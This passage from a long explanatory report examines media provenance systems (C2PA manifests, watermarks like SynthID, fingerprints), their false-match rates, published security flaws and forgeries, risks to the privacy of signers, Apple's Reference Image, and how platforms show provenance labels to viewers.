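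The video fingerprints identified between 44% and 65% of altered clips. After a simulated screen recording, four of the eight ranked the right clip first more than 95% of the time, but another, vPDQ, never ranked it first. Most of the fingerprints failed on small crops. When the researchers shrank a clip and placed it in the corner of another video, as people do in reaction videos, the watermark failed and no fingerprint ranked the right clip first in more than 20% of cases.

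All these experiments simulated sharing on the researchers' own computers. The closest evidence from real platforms is the September 2026 audit of AI labels, in which Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect some of their own files after the platforms had removed most other signals.

Deliberate removal is easier than these figures suggest. Kazempourradi and colleagues defeated every neural fingerprint they attacked, using changes too small to see. According to the Microsoft report, advanced attackers such as governments will probably be able to undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints.

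### How errors add up

Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if few files carry a watermark. Suppose 1% of uploads carry one, and a detector finds 95% of those and wrongly reports a watermark in 0.1% of the others. For a million uploads:

| | Watermarked | Not watermarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports a watermark | 9,500 | 990 | 10,490 |
| Detector reports nothing | 500 | 989,010 | 989,510 |
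| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

About 91% of the alarms are right (9,500 of 10,490). If only 0.1% of uploads carried a watermark, the same detector would correctly flag 950 uploads and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alarms would be right. This is why Jia and colleagues argue that people should judge a false alarm rate against how common the marked content is.

With a billion uploads and the original figures, the detector would wrongly flag 990,000 files. A platform that labels every flagged file as AI-generated would mislabel many genuine photographs. A false alarm rate of one in a million would reduce the number of wrongly flagged files to 990.

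Fingerprints need much lower error rates, because the service compares each upload with every entry in its database. If U is the number of uploads, N the number of registered files and p the chance that two unrelated files match, then

expected false matches = U × N × p

If the probability p of a false match in each comparison is one in ten million, a service that checks a billion uploads against ten million registered files would produce about a billion false matches, or one per upload on average. Reducing p to one in a billion would still leave about ten million false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues couldn't test rates that low, even with nearly 100,000 registered images.

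Matching is even harder when a collection contains different images that look almost the same. The benchmark's product catalogue contained the same designs in different colours or on different products. When the researchers counted these as separate files, they had to make the matching so strict that no method found more than 24% of the altered copies. A news archive could have the same problem, because photographers often take several almost identical frames of one scene.

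Watermark identifiers can also produce false matches. TrustMark's decoder applies error correction to whatever bits it reads, so it sometimes turns random noise into a valid identifier. Depending on the version, this happened with 6% to 15% of unmarked images when the researchers tested each image in four forms. None of these identifiers matched the one recorded for the image, so a service can avoid most of these errors by checking the identifier against its registry before reporting a watermark.

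The 256-bit watermarks use a looser test. For PixelSeal, the researchers accepted an identifier if at least 167 bits agreed. If an unmarked picture produces random bits, the chance of this for one identifier is

P = Σ C(256, i) ÷ 2²⁵⁶, for i from 167 to 256

which is about 0.6 in a million. That is fine for checking one suspected source. But a search through ten million identifiers would produce about six false matches for every unmarked picture. The service would have to demand closer agreement, and would then miss more of the badly damaged copies.

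### Which combinations Microsoft considers reliable

*Media Integrity and Authentication* examines what a validator should conclude when it can check a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. It assumes that a company creates and signs the media on secure servers and keeps databases linking the watermark and the fingerprint to the stored manifest. It lists 60 combinations of results that errors or attacks could produce.

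Only 20 of the 60 combinations give high confidence. In these, either the file has a valid manifest whose hash matches, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The combinations aren't equally likely, so this doesn't mean that a third of files would qualify.

| What the validator finds | Microsoft's confidence |
|---|---|
| Valid manifest in the file, hash matches | High |
| No manifest, watermark leads to a stored manifest, hash matches | High |
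| No manifest, watermark leads to a stored manifest, hash differs | Low |
| No manifest, watermark readable, stored manifest missing | Lowest, or no conclusion |
| Only a fingerprint match | Lowest, and a person must check it |

A file could fall under the second situation if a program had deleted its manifest without recompressing the picture. But social networks normally recompress pictures, so nearly every record recovered from a social media post would fall into the low-confidence group, including the flood photograph's.

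Microsoft rules out using fingerprints to establish provenance with high confidence because different pictures can have matching fingerprints and the databases are expensive to run at scale. It still considers fingerprints useful to investigators who examine each match by hand.

Microsoft's report advises makers of validation tools to consider showing the public only high-confidence results, and to mark any others clearly. This would protect people from misleading matches but also hide the newspaper's record from the reader who needs it. C2PA's guidance instead lets the user compare the candidate match with the picture. That seems better for the flood photograph, because the reader only needs to see that the same scene appeared in a newspaper two years ago. Microsoft's caution makes more sense for automatic labels, which nobody checks before they appear.

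### Making real media look synthetic, and the reverse

Microsoft's report also discusses the risk of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic. Some of these attacks require no false statement. Suppose someone who wants to discredit the flood photograph uses an AI tool to remove a leaf from the water. The tool adds its watermark and signs a manifest, which accurately records that AI changed part of the picture. A website that checks only for the watermark might then label the whole scene as AI-generated.

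With the full manifest, a validator could show a thumbnail of the original and mark the small area that the tool changed, so viewers could see that the flood was real. A watermark that only signals the use of AI would be the same whether the tool removed a leaf or invented the flood.

In the opposite case, someone removes the signals from a generated image and gets it signed as a camera photograph. The main defence is to detect the misuse of the signing key and update the trust list. A watermark would help only if it survived the attempt to remove it.

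### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A file can pass both the signature check and the watermark check even when its manifest contradicts its watermark. Nemecek and colleagues demonstrated this with 500 AI-generated images that carried a PixelSeal watermark identifying them as synthetic. They signed the images with manifests that described human editing and didn't mention AI. The signatures were valid and the watermarks readable, because neither check uses the other's result.

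The researchers submitted one of these images to the public Verify website, which presented it as edited by a person. The site warned only that it didn't recognise the certificate, since the researchers had issued it themselves.

They propose a simple cross-check with four basic outcomes:

| | No AI watermark | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | Nothing to go on | Probably synthetic, history unknown |
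| Valid manifest | Rely on the manifest | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI, contradictory if it doesn't |

The cross-check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including contradictory files that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through the simulated screenshot before signing. But the test used only one robust watermark, and the researchers controlled both the marking and the detection. The test also included no genuine signed photographs, so it didn't measure how often the check would wrongly flag an honest photographer's work.

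When a signed record and a watermark contradict each other, the contradiction doesn't show which is wrong. The signer may have hidden the use of AI or edited a file without knowing where it came from. Someone may also have copied an AI watermark onto a real photograph. A platform should therefore investigate the conflict rather than automatically trust the watermark.

Nemecek and colleagues suggest that editing programs could check a file for watermarks before signing it. This would catch honest mistakes while the program could still add the missing information. But the program would need access to detectors from many competing companies, some of which keep their detectors private to make their watermarks harder to remove.

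### SynthID and the public checking tools

Google and OpenAI now use both C2PA manifests and SynthID, Google's watermark. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that a separate encoder adds the watermark after a model produces the picture, so the same system works with any image generator. Google can adapt the information in the watermark to different models and uses. The designers also had to decide when the detector should give no answer, which reduces false alarms but leaves some users without a result.

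Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026, after more than a year of limited testing. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, describes it as a way to check for content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that the site accepts images, video and audio and recognises SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

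OpenAI's checking page looks for both C2PA metadata and SynthID, but it covers only images and audio made with OpenAI's tools. Someone with a suspicious video would have to use Google's site.

Both tools are more useful when they find something. A SynthID watermark is strong evidence that AI made or edited a file, but its absence proves little, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or the watermark may not have survived.

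Public detectors also help attackers, who can alter a file repeatedly and check each time whether the watermark is still readable. Microsoft's report recommends extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. Google bars bulk queries, which slows repeated testing. Rijo reports that Google deletes uploaded files after returning the result but keeps a signature of the media for 24 hours.

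TikTok also uses invisible watermarks for its AI labels. A platform that watermarks its copy of an AI video can recognise the video when someone downloads it and reposts it without the manifest. But if only that platform can read the watermark, the video loses its label when someone posts it elsewhere.

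## Forged records, security flaws and the privacy of signers

Even if the flood photograph reaches readers with its record intact, they must still decide how far to rely on a valid signature. That depends on what the signer knew, how secure the device was, and how thoroughly the validator checks. Each has failed in public since 2024. Some of the weaknesses are mistakes, but C2PA accepted others to protect the privacy of people who make and view media.

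### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature protects the record, but Jia and colleagues point out that it can't reveal events nobody recorded or show that the scene was genuine. If the photographer had staged the flood or photographed one on a computer screen, the phone would have signed the picture in the same way.

C2PA doesn't dispute this. In a white paper from September 2025, it describes Content Credentials as "not a cure-all for misinformation" and as a complement to fact-checking, media literacy and forensic tools. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. This helps when the signer is a newspaper the viewer knows, but much less when the signer is a phone, because a phone model has no reputation that viewers can use to judge whether a photo shows what it appears to show.

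Even a careful signer can be wrong. In March 2024 BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, began attaching Content Credentials to some of its pictures and videos. Much of this material came from people whose devices didn't sign anything, so the BBC used C2PA's signatures to attach its journalists' notes on how they had verified it, as BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* explains. PetaPixel's *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images* (2024) reported that the BBC had used Content Credentials to verify an early example, a video of a shootout in a Haitian cemetery.

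On 28 March the BBC added a correction to *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*. Some of the gunfire in the video was misleading because a social media user had edited it in from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted the passage and updated its commentary.

The false sound was already in the video when it reached the BBC, so no hash or signature could have exposed it. The correction also couldn't reach any signed copy saved before 28 March, which would still have matched its signature and carried the original notes. But the notes showed who had checked the video and who had to correct it, which viewers of an anonymous post would not have known.

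### Five security goals

A staged scene defeats provenance without altering the record. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, reports that the record itself also has weaknesses. The researchers work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the company Hacker Factor. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the Conformance Program. They also built formal models of C2PA's protocols to search systematically for ways an attacker could interfere.

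C2PA makes only two security claims, which the researchers call claim integrity and weak file integrity. They added three goals that they consider essential for any provenance system.

| Goal | What it requires | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the record | Validators may accept records signed with keys known to be compromised |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes outside the exclusion range | Someone with a compromised key can sign a changed file |
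| Timestamp agreement | The signing software and the validator agree on the time | Someone can replace the timestamp without detection |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same rules and trust lists agree | Validators contradict each other about the same image |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect any change to the file, including ordinary metadata | Bytes in the exclusion range can change without detection |

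The researchers conclude that C2PA fails all five goals. The failure to check for compromised keys is enough by itself to defeat every one of them. C2PA never promised strong file integrity, but most viewers would expect it because they have no way of knowing that part of a signed file is unprotected.

### Replaceable timestamps

Golaszewski and colleagues found the timestamp problem through their formal models. If s is the phone's signature, the timestamp that the authority returns is

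T = Sign(authority's key, H(s) ‖ time)

The timestamp T depends on the signature s, but nothing the phone signs refers to T, so a validator can't tell whether the timestamp it sees is the original.

A replacement timestamp correctly shows that the signature existed by the later date, but readers will take that date as the date of signing. If the stranger had the phone's original file with a replacement timestamp from this morning, the record would appear to support the caption it should disprove. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so replacing a timestamp can make a picture look newer but not older. Anyone who kept a copy with the first timestamp could still prove the earlier date.

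The researchers altered the timestamp on a test image, and validators displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be original. They suggest putting evidence of the time in an assertion that the signer signs, so that nobody can replace the evidence without breaking the signature.

### Revoked keys, altered locations and expired records

When a signing key leaks or a device turns out to be insecure, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if validators check whether it has been revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues found that many conforming validators don't check properly and that some still accept certificates known to be compromised.

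Validators also disagreed about whether the same image was valid, and in some cases about whether AI had generated it. The researchers blame missing information in manifests, such as the version number, overly loose rules, and a certification process that never examines a product's source code. They add that the Conformance Program sets no security requirements for validators. Two picture editors who check the same file with different tools may therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both tools have passed certification.

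The exclusion range caused a more visible failure with photographs from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stores GPS coordinates in bytes that the hard binding leaves out. The researchers changed the coordinates in one photograph and opened it in ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, which displayed the false location and detected no change. For a news photograph, this could be worse than having no location at all, because a stranger could make the flood appear to have happened in another city by changing only the coordinates.

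Some records fail without any attacker. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US rules require officials to keep certain election records for 22 months and broadcasters to keep political advertisements for two years, so a provenance record that lasts one year is of little use for either. A trusted timestamp protects against ordinary expiry, so this is one of the easier problems to fix for new files.

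Golaszewski and colleagues report that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, incorporate some of their suggestions. Version 2.3 still leaves the online revocation check optional and still allows exclusion ranges. The researchers say version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. Their analysis predates version 2.5, from October, so it doesn't show which of the flaws remain in the current standard.

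They advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The advice is sound where a decision would rest on a validator's result alone, as it might with an automatic label or a court exhibit. It is too strict for a newsroom that treats the record as one piece of evidence and can call the photographer.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In early September 2025, Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, showed that Nikon's Z6 III would sign pictures it shouldn't. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the weakness as one Nikon couldn't simply fix. Horshack's first forgery involved a photograph of a screenshot. A later one, published in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image, so it would show none of the glare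 or screen patterns that can reveal a photographed display.

Nikon confirmed the problem and suspended its Authenticity Service, according to the notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*. It then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Nikon apologised in a later notice, in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, and promised to announce when the service would resume.

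The suspension stopped photographers from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images until their owners synchronised them with Nikon's cloud service. Online validators also kept accepting the signatures, although PetaPixel pointed out that C2PA's software toolkit contains code for checking revocation.

Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they submitted Horshack's AI image to two conforming validators. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, Verifieddit reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Revocation was the strongest measure open to Nikon and harmed every honest photographer using the service, but viewers could still see the forgery pass validation.

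### Forged captures from a Pixel phone

Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the Conformance Program's highest security rating, has stronger protection than Nikon's camera had. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published on 25 August, includes an AI-generated image that validated as an unedited photograph from this app. Buchanan also posted a video that YouTube labelled as "captured with a camera", though no camera had captured it.

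The phone's security chip kept its keys secret throughout. But a forger doesn't need a copy of the key if a compromised phone will sign the wrong picture, because the signature passes validation either way.

Buchanan writes that he told the relevant companies at least 90 days before publishing. On the day he published, the camera label disappeared from the video's description, and he assumed Google had removed it by hand. He then linked to another video instead. Removing one label does not address other forgeries, and viewers got no guidance on how to regard pictures from other Pixel phones.

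A year earlier, Google (2025) had written in its account of the Pixel 10 that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security patches. Buchanan argues that patches aren't enough, because some weaknesses are in the hardware of phones people already own, and because governments and phone-forensics companies collect software flaws that nobody else knows about. He concludes that C2PA on Android is broken and that nobody can realistically repair it.

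His demonstration proves that a skilled attacker can produce a forged capture, even against the best-rated app. It doesn't suggest that many Pixel photographs are forgeries. His stronger conclusion, that repair is unrealistic, is less certain, because he also found that his original method stopped working on a Samsung phone after a security update, so manufacturers can evidently make such attacks harder. But a government that wants to forge evidence of an atrocity, or discredit real evidence of one, can spend more on an attack than a hobbyist can, and a false "captured with a camera" label would do the most damage in such cases.

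### Weak points that protect privacy

Two of the gaps that Golaszewski and colleagues found help protect privacy. Skipping the online revocation check keeps a viewer's activity private, and exclusion ranges let a photographer remove a location after taking the picture. Requiring every check and hashing every byte would make forgery harder but would also expose more about viewers and photographers.

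The researchers argue that C2PA could have had both. Under its rules, a validator that goes online must query the certificate authority about one particular certificate. C2PA forbids revocation lists, which a validator could download whole and search on the user's device. The authority would then learn only that somebody had fetched the list. For locations, they propose additional signatures in place of unprotected bytes, so that a photographer could remove the coordinates but nobody could change them without detection.

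These answers are convincing for a camera that uses one certificate for years. Revocation lists work less well for phones that use many certificates so that their owners' pictures can't be linked, because the list could become very long.

### Risks to sources and activists

Golaszewski and colleagues worry about records that people can't rely on, but a reliable record may be more dangerous for someone who needs to stay anonymous. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that trains people to document abuses on video, examined this danger in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026. Its lead author, Jacobo Castellanos, co-chairs C2PA's Threats and Harms Task Force, according to his Tech Policy Press profile, *Jacobo Castellanos*.

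According to WITNESS (2026), about thirty experts reviewed the report, which sets out seven fictional scenarios. It groups the causes of harm into misuse of regulation, capture of the technical architecture, and failures of implementation.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes one of the scenarios, in which a documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches these details to every file she exports, using an optional identity extension to C2PA. The setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file still contains her name.

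She sent the file directly rather than through a social network, which would probably have stripped the record, as platforms did in the tests described earlier. Soft bindings would weaken that accidental protection by making a stripped record recoverable. A source who has learned to delete metadata before sending a file may not know that someone could still recover the record.

In another scenario, a human rights organisation leaves all names out of its footage from a conflict zone, but the manifests still identify the tool that signed them. The organisation uses the same tool to publish under its own name in places where its staff are safer. A hostile government compares the conflict footage with this public archive, notes that few groups in the region use the tool, and works out who was filming, even though no individual record contains anything sensitive. Similarly, the locations, times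 and device details in months of published work could reveal a photographer's movements.

Checking a record can also compromise the privacy of the person checking it. Some validators contact a remote server, whose logs can show who looked up which picture, from where and when. WITNESS notes that C2PA's specifications include no consent mechanism or opt-out for this. Creators leave similar traces when their software requests a timestamp or stores a manifest online.

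Governments could make disclosure compulsory. According to WITNESS, a law requiring journalists to register with a national authority before signing would need no change to the specification and would be technically indistinguishable from a legitimate use. WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term is a well-intentioned regulator who requires C2PA records without realising what else they can contain.

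The scenarios are invented, so they show what the standard permits but not how often such harm occurs. But most of them could happen without anyone breaking the cryptography or having special skill, and the filmmaker's requires only a bad default setting.

### C2PA's own safeguards

The C2PA standard has never required a person's name. Since its first version, it has allowed signers to be anonymous, to use a pseudonym, or to be a service or device. Identity statements are optional, and redaction can remove many assertions later. C2PA also keeps a running assessment of possible harms, organised around the technology's purposes, its users and the other people it affects.

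C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* warns that prices in the markets for journalism and creative work may come to depend on whether content carries an origin record. This would disadvantage marginalised communities and smaller media whose members lack the tools or can't use them consistently for privacy reasons. A freelancer in a dangerous place could then have to choose between a record that might identify her and a lower fee. The choice would become harder if the public learned to distrust unsigned pictures, as some supporters of the standard hope.

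The safeguards also apply more to the format than to the products that use it. The filmmaker's software overrides them without breaking a rule, the kind of failure the World Privacy Forum warned about. Redaction can't remove the signer's certificate, because a validator needs it to check the signature.

### Signing without being recognised

A certificate can identify someone even if it contains no name. If a phone signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone can gather those pictures and treat them as one person's work. A single picture posted under the photographer's real name then reveals who took all the others.

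One way to stop viewers from linking two images to the same signer is to use a new certificate for every picture. However, Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the issuer can still recognise and trace each certificate. The approach also complicates key management, which Paquin considers hard in practice. Google had to address tracing by the issuer on the Pixel 10, because its own servers certify the phones' new keys.

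Unlinkable signatures give the signer more control. In BBS, the leading candidate, an issuer signs a credential with several attributes, such as membership of a press association. For each picture, the holder derives a separate proof that reveals only the attributes they choose. A photographer could prove membership without giving a name. But BBS is still being standardised, and C2PA would have to extend its specification to accept it.

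A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact about data without disclosing the data. A signer could use one to prove that it holds an acceptable certificate without revealing the certificate. This could help the human rights organisation if the proof showed only that its tool was on the trust list, and not which tool it was. However, viewers could then no longer tell whether a phone or an editing program had signed the file. The proof would also have to show that the hidden certificate had not been revoked, because otherwise signatures from a compromised camera could still be accepted.

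Researchers have applied the same idea to the fingerprints that signers store in manifests to guard against copied watermarks. A validator accepts a recovered manifest if

‖φ_q − φ_ref‖ ≤ R

where φ_q is the fingerprint of the picture on the screen, φ_ref is the stored one, and R is the largest difference allowed. But if φ_ref is public, anyone can compare it with the fingerprints in other manifests and discover connections between images. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes to keep the stored fingerprint hidden while still proving that the two are close enough. This protects the link between pictures. It does nothing to hide the signer's certificate, so a photographer at risk would need both kinds of protection.

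### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple took a different approach with Reference Image, which is meant to solve the security and privacy problems together. Apple required that the picture show what the sensor captured, that the system withstand a compromised phone, and that an outsider be unable to tell whether two pictures came from the same device.

Each camera sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half. When the photographer turns on the reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state that prevents its own software from changing the pixels. Once the sensor has signed the raw data, the phone's security chip signs the details that come from elsewhere, such as the digital zoom. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, summarise the two signatures as

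σ₁ = Sign(sensor's key, R ‖ h)

σ₂ = Sign(security chip's key, H(σ₁) ‖ M)

where R is the raw picture, h is a hash that covers the timestamp and the device's records, and M is the camera metadata. Because h is inside the data that the sensor signs, nobody can replace that timestamp without breaking σ₁. C2PA's timestamps lack this protection.

The phone fetches a new timestamp about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one as the lower bound on the capture time. When the network fails, this bound can be far from the upper bound. If the phone received its last timestamp at 9:00, took the flood picture at 9:10 and reconnected at 14:00, the record would prove only that the phone took the picture between 9:00 and 14:00.

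Apple calls the result a secure digital negative, and it stays on the phone. If the photographer chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, which processes personal data on Apple's servers without giving staff access to it. The servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor belongs to that phone, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign it. Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so nobody can use the signature to link two pictures by the same photographer. The system also doesn't need a location.

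In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Sam Gregory (2026) calls Apple's approach the most reliable yet for ensuring that a photograph shows reality. Gregory worked on capture tools at WITNESS for more than a decade and on C2PA's harms modelling, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He also credits Apple with planning for failure. A private AI model scores whether the raw data looks like it came from one of Apple's sensors, and if a sensor's pictures become too physically implausible, Apple can revoke all of them. Nikon could revoke certificates but had to rely on other companies' validators to detect the revocations.

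Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. Gregory notes that specialist capture apps have included such checks for some time. These checks matter more as other attacks get harder. Buchanan, writing before the launch, expected Apple's control over its hardware to push forgers towards taking pictures of screens.

Few people can use Reference Image, which also works only with the main camera of two iPhone models. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), it wasn't available in China at launch, and people in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) describes a design from ETH Zurich that would extend signing inside the sensor chip to video and sound, but the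 design is a research proposal, not a product.

### What the photographer gives Apple

To develop a picture, Apple's servers have to decrypt it. Husain and Nguyen ask whether anything prevents the software that does this from keeping some of what it sees. Before sending data, a phone confirms that the server runs a program Apple has approved and entered in a public log. For a program B with hash m(B), the phone accepts if

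the server's proof of m(B) is valid, and m(B) is in the log

Neither condition concerns what the program does with the picture.

They built a small imitation of the system and ran two approved programs on 27 public-domain photographs. Both programs passed every check and returned byte-identical files, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data of the kind that AI training produces. From that data, the researchers reconstructed the program's 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

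The experiment doesn't show that Apple keeps or learns from anyone's pictures, as the researchers explicitly say. The recovered images were also tiny, and the program could have saved them outright in about 48 kilobytes. But even for larger pictures, approval and identical output don't rule out copying. Apple publishes its server software so that outsiders can inspect it, which makes secret copying riskier. However, earlier research found that nobody could rebuild the shipped programs from the published source code to confirm that they match, so inspection has limits.

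According to Apple's privacy notice, as Husain and Nguyen describe it, the company can't access the raw photograph but does receive sensor identifiers and some photo metadata. Apple may keep some information as business records after a user turns the feature off. It needs to recognise a sensor to revoke that sensor's pictures. The photographer is therefore hidden from viewers, but perhaps not completely from Apple or from an authority that can compel Apple to hand over its records.

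| Remedy | What it hides from viewers | Who might still link the pictures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Chosen assertions | Anyone, if the certificate is reused | Someone has to know what to remove |
| One-use certificates | That two pictures share a signer | The certificate issuer | A new certificate for every picture |
| Unlinkable signatures | Every attribute the signer withholds | Probably nobody, from the signature alone | Changes to C2PA and its validators |
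| Zero-knowledge proofs | The certificate itself | Probably nobody, from the proof alone | More computation, and harder revocation |
| Apple Reference Image | Which phone took the picture | Possibly Apple | Raw pictures go to Apple's servers, and few phones support it |

Reference Image offers the strongest protection on sale today for an activist whose main fear is other viewers. Someone who fears a government with legal power over Apple would be better protected by a signature that even its issuer can't trace, but C2PA doesn't yet support one. Neither would help the filmmaker, because her editing software would still attach her name. She needs software that leaves her name out unless she asks to include it.

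## How provenance is displayed to viewers

Suppose the flood photograph reaches a reader with its record intact, and every check passes. The record contains three signed manifests, each with a chain of certificates, but the reader is scrolling past the photograph on a phone. A designer has to summarize the record so that the reader can understand it at a glance, without suggesting that the checks prove the picture is true.

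No single display suits every viewer. *Does provenance build trust?*, an account of design research at the BBC, explains that the full data would overwhelm most people. Some viewers know little about how media is made and don't want the details, while others want to examine everything themselves.

### C2PA's four levels

C2PA recommends four levels of disclosure in its guidance for designers. Level 1 is a small sign that a record exists, and level 2 is a summary. Level 3 shows the whole history, and level 4 gives investigators the technical data, usually in a separate tool. The Content Authenticity Initiative calls this progressive disclosure, because people see only what they need at that moment and can ask for more.

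Suppose the photographer, besides cropping the picture and adjusting its colours, used an AI tool in the editing program to remove a blurred raindrop from one corner. Under C2PA's guidance, the four levels might look like this (the wording is invented):

| Level | How the reader gets there | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Indicator | It is beside the picture | The "cr" icon |
| 2. Summary | One tap | "Signed by [publishing software] on [date]. Taken with a camera. One small area edited with AI." |
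| 3. Detailed view | Another tap | Separate entries for the phone, the editing program and the publishing software, with thumbnails, the list of edits and the area the AI tool changed |
| 4. Forensic tool | A separate website or program | Every assertion, hash, certificate and timestamp, with the result of each check |

The summary is the hardest level to write. A summary of only the newest manifest would show that the newspaper's software resized and published the picture but leave out the crop and the AI edit. C2PA notes that earlier displays did this, and recommends summarising the whole history. The summary also names the software as the signer, and names the newspaper only if the newspaper added an identity statement.

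At levels 2 and 3, C2PA wants displays to distinguish what the signer vouches for from what it only passes on, using phrases such as "Recorded by the capture device" and "Entered by the creator". A reader could then see that the phone recorded the time of the flood picture but a person typed the caption.

Even the detailed view may be incomplete, because C2PA says creators should be able to leave out their editing history, except for the use of generative AI. The photographer could therefore withhold the crop, which might have cut somebody out of the scene, but not the trivial use of generative AI to remove the raindrop.

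### Icons, wording and warnings

The icon is a pin containing the letters "cr". C2PA asks platforms to put it in a consistent place and not to add a tick or the word "valid", because an icon without a warning should already mean that the record has passed its checks. Leaving out the tick also makes the icon look less like a verdict. But C2PA says that the icon's resemblance to the copyright and Creative Commons symbols gives it "a level of trust and authority", which seems at odds with its intended meaning of only "there is more information here".

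When C2PA introduced the icon, it said that creators could etch it into images and video. It later advised designers to keep the icon out of the pixels, because anyone can paste a copy onto a generated picture. The later advice is better, because a pasted icon survives a screenshot and a viewer who never taps it won't discover that there is no record behind it.

For the text, C2PA prefers "Signed by" to technical terms such as "claim generator". It wants the name "Content Credentials" left untranslated and the rest put into the viewer's language. A record that passes needs no further comment, but one with a problem should carry a warning:

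| Problem | C2PA's suggestion |
|---|---|
| The signer isn't on the app's trust list | Show the record with a warning such as "The identity of the signer can't be verified" |
| Someone edited a signed photo in a program that doesn't support C2PA | Show the camera's record, but warn that it is incomplete |
| Someone tampered with the record, or the picture's hash doesn't match | Hide the record, or say that it has a problem and can't be viewed |

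The last two rows can describe the same file, because editing a signed photo in an unsupported program normally breaks the hash. One app could show the camera's history with a caution and another could show nothing, and both would be following the guidance.

Hiding a broken record makes an altered file look like one that nobody signed. This barely helps forgers, who can delete the record anyway, and it avoids casting suspicion on honest people who only re-saved a picture. But it also hides a useful clue from careful viewers, so a detailed view or a checking tool should still report the failure.

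### What the platforms show

Platforms have mostly designed their own displays. An appendix to *Media Integrity and Authentication* shows how five platforms displayed the same AI-generated image, signed on 17 February 2026. LinkedIn displayed the "cr" icon automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the uploader first switched on an AI label. Those four might have labeled the image anyway, since all of them can also add labels themselves.

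The table combines these examples with the survey of platform policies in *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) and with *Instagram AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026). The last column also draws on the Washington Post's October 2025 test, in which no platform let viewers open the video's record.

| Platform | What triggers the display | What viewers see | Taps to the details | Is the signer named? |
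|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn (February 2026) | A C2PA record | The "cr" icon | One | Yes |
| Facebook and Instagram (2025 to November 2026) | The uploader's declaration, signals in the file, or the use of Meta's AI tools | "AI info" | One, or more if the label is in the post's menu | No |
| TikTok (2025) | The uploader's declaration, a C2PA record or detection software | "Creator labeled as AI-generated", if the uploader declared it | One, to a general page about AI content | No |
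| YouTube (2025, in a web browser) | The uploader's declaration or YouTube's own decision | "Altered or synthetic content", under "How this content was made" | One, to expand the description and see the label at all | No |

LinkedIn comes closest to C2PA's design. According to GDPRLocal's *LinkedIn Content Credentials*, tapping the icon shows whether AI generated or edited any part of the file, which app or device was involved, who created the file, who issued the credential and when. LinkedIn is introducing the feature gradually, so some accounts and posts don't have it. Adobe says its portfolio site Behance also shows the icon. It also offers a Chrome extension that displays Content Credentials on any website that has kept them.

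The other platforms in the table show viewers their own statement instead of the record. Instagram, for example, might label the flood photograph "AI info" because of the raindrop but not show the photograph's two-year-old timestamp.

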